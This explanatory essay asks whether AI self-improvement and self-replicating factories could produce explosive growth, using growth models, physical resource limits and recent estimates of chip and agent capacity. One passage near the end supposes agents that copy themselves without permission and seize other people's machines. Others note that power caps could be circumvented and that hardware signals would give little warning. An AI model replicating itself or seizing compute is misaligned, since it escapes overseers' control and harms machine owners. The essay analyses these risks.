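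Progress can be fast without becoming infinite. Ord points out that if AI made research only ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he thought self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, but still considered one credible.

Measurements may also fail to show in time whether capability is heading for infinity on a definite date. If it grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is always finite, though the first few months of measurements might suggest otherwise.

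### When the resources would run out

A finite stock can run out without infinite growth. Suppose the prime-searching program's fuel use follows the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million units a day, with ten days at each level. After 50 days the program has burned less than 2 percent of its million units, and the rest lasts about seven hours. Under the differential equation, the stock would run out on day 10, so the fixed generation time delays exhaustion by 40 days but doesn't make it any less abrupt.

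To burn that much fuel, the program would need about 3.3 million machines ready to run, and better software does not create machines. While the software loop runs on fixed chips, electricity use stays flat, even if the number or ability of the agents grows a thousandfold. Resource use rises only when someone builds more hardware, which may take years. Electricity use and chip sales would therefore give little warning of a software explosion. By the time they started to rise, the agents might already have found ways to build much faster.

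### Factories that build factories

In economic models, self-replicating machines speed up growth more reliably than self-improving ones. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI automates nearly all work. If machines take over production, so that they can replicate themselves, growth speeds up dramatically even without automated research. Automating research, so that machines can improve themselves, would make this happen sooner but might not be enough by itself.

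*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organization Forethought, ranks the loops in a similar order. It gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology 65 percent, and the production of more chips 80 percent. These estimates are judgments, but the order makes sense because building another chip factory does not require new ideas, while improving software or chip technology does.

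In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought applied this reasoning to the whole physical economy and described three stages.

| Stage | What changes | Forethought's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labor | AI tells human workers what to do | Output rises tenfold within a few years |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots replace human physical labor and build more robots and factories | Doubles about once a year |
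| Nanotechnology | Very small machines build products and copies of themselves | Doubles in days or weeks |

Only the second and third stages involve replicators. In the first stage, better instructions can make workers more productive but do not create more workers, so the gains are large but eventually end. The estimate for the second stage assumes existing physical technology and full automation of mental work. The estimate for the third stage, nanotechnology, relies on comparisons with living things and on experience curves, which describe how costs fall as an industry makes more of a product. This estimate is by far the weakest of the three because nobody has built such machines.

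A group of factories could double in size every year on favorable assumptions, but it would have to make almost nothing for anyone else. Suppose the group needs three years to produce equipment worth as much as its own, and loses 5 percent of its equipment to wear each year. If all its output goes into expansion, it grows at a continuous rate of 28 percent a year and doubles in about 2.4 years. If robots run it around the clock instead of for one shift a day, output and wear both triple, and it doubles in about ten months.

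NASA's 1980 design for a lunar factory assumed a replication time of one year, while Freitas and Merkle's curve gives ten years for a machine of that size. Robot factories would also have to produce everything they need. A factory that depends on outside suppliers for its chips can grow only as fast as the chip supply. This might not limit it at first, since sales of AI chips are more than doubling each year. But a population that doubles every two weeks would soon need more chips than an industry growing at that yearly rate could supply.

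### Heat, land and ore

The largest AI data center operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated that the center's computing equipment drew 946 megawatts. The table starts from machinery that uses one gigawatt, about the same amount. The second column is roughly all the power people generated in 2000. The third is the extra heat that would warm Freitas's simplified Earth by 4 °C.

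| Doubling time | Time to reach 10¹³ watts | Time to reach 10¹⁶ watts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40 years | 70 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 23 years |
| 2 weeks | 6 months | 11 months |

Solar power would avoid much of the extra heat, because the Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches the ground, but the panels need land. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square meter and panels turn a fifth of it into electricity, one gigawatt requires 25 square kilometers. After 22 doublings, the panels would cover 70 percent of the Earth's land.

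Some minerals would run short much earlier. The 1972 Club of Rome report listed enough chromium reserves for 420 years at a constant rate of mining. By the exhaustion formula, they would last about eight years if demand doubled every year. Recycling, poorer ores and substitutes would make the supply last longer, as they did in the report's fuller model. But poorer ores also take longer to mine and refine, which lengthens the replication time. Growth would probably slow as inputs became harder to get, well before the machines used up any of them.

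Physical limits also apply to a single data center. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) translates limits on power, cooling and data transfer into ceilings on how fast an AI can improve, and works out when these ceilings alone rule out infinite growth. It also proposes power caps as a way to deliberately slow improvement. A power cap limits how much computing an AI can do each second, but the AI could still learn to achieve more with the same computing, so the cap would need to be strict to stop a loop of software self-improvement.

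### What is growing now

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This is fast exponential growth, but it is not super-exponential, which would require the growth rate to rise.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Dividing this by the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly chip sales would not show how much more agent work each chip could do, because the 4.6-fold figure counts all the chips sold so far. A company that owns 100 chips and buys another 160 every year has 2.6 times as many after one year, even though its purchases haven't grown.

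The 4.6-fold growth should be compared with the 2.6-fold growth that Li found in the raw computing capacity of all chips sold so far, which gives a ratio of about 1.8. Even this ratio is weak evidence about the software loop, because Epoch AI attributes the gain largely to newer chips that are better suited to running agents. Epoch AI also expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

The share of research that AI does measures the loop more directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later let agents write and edit whole files. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

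A quarter of the work does not produce a quarter of an explosion. If AI does a share s of the work in no time, and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

With s at 26 percent, the factor is only 1.35. At 90 percent it is 10, and at 99 percent it is 100, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. The actual gain in August was probably smaller than 1.35, since supervision also takes time. But the share rose quickly in six months, and if it keeps rising, a small acceleration could soon become a very large one.

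### Who pays for the growth

In the forest model, agents gather the wood from which they make more agents. The number of AI agents is growing quickly, but AI companies buy the chips, arrange the power and decide how many agents to run. If the companies stopped paying, the number of agents would stop growing, however capable the agents were. The exceptions would be agents that copied themselves without permission and either paid for their own computing or took over other people's machines.

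Agents can also contribute indirectly, when companies use the agents' earnings to buy more chips. This is the economic loop in the model by Davidson and colleagues. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to buy and install, earns $17,500 a year in rent and costs $5,000 a year to run. If owners spend the whole surplus on new chips, the number of chips grows by about 42 percent a year. Raw capacity grew by 160 percent in the year Li studied. On these assumptions, earnings could pay for about a quarter of that growth, and investors would have to pay for the rest.

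The agents' earnings could cover more of the expansion if agents learned to do more valuable work or chips became cheaper. People would still decide whether to reinvest that money. The agents would direct their own growth only if they controlled the money or the machines used to build new machines.
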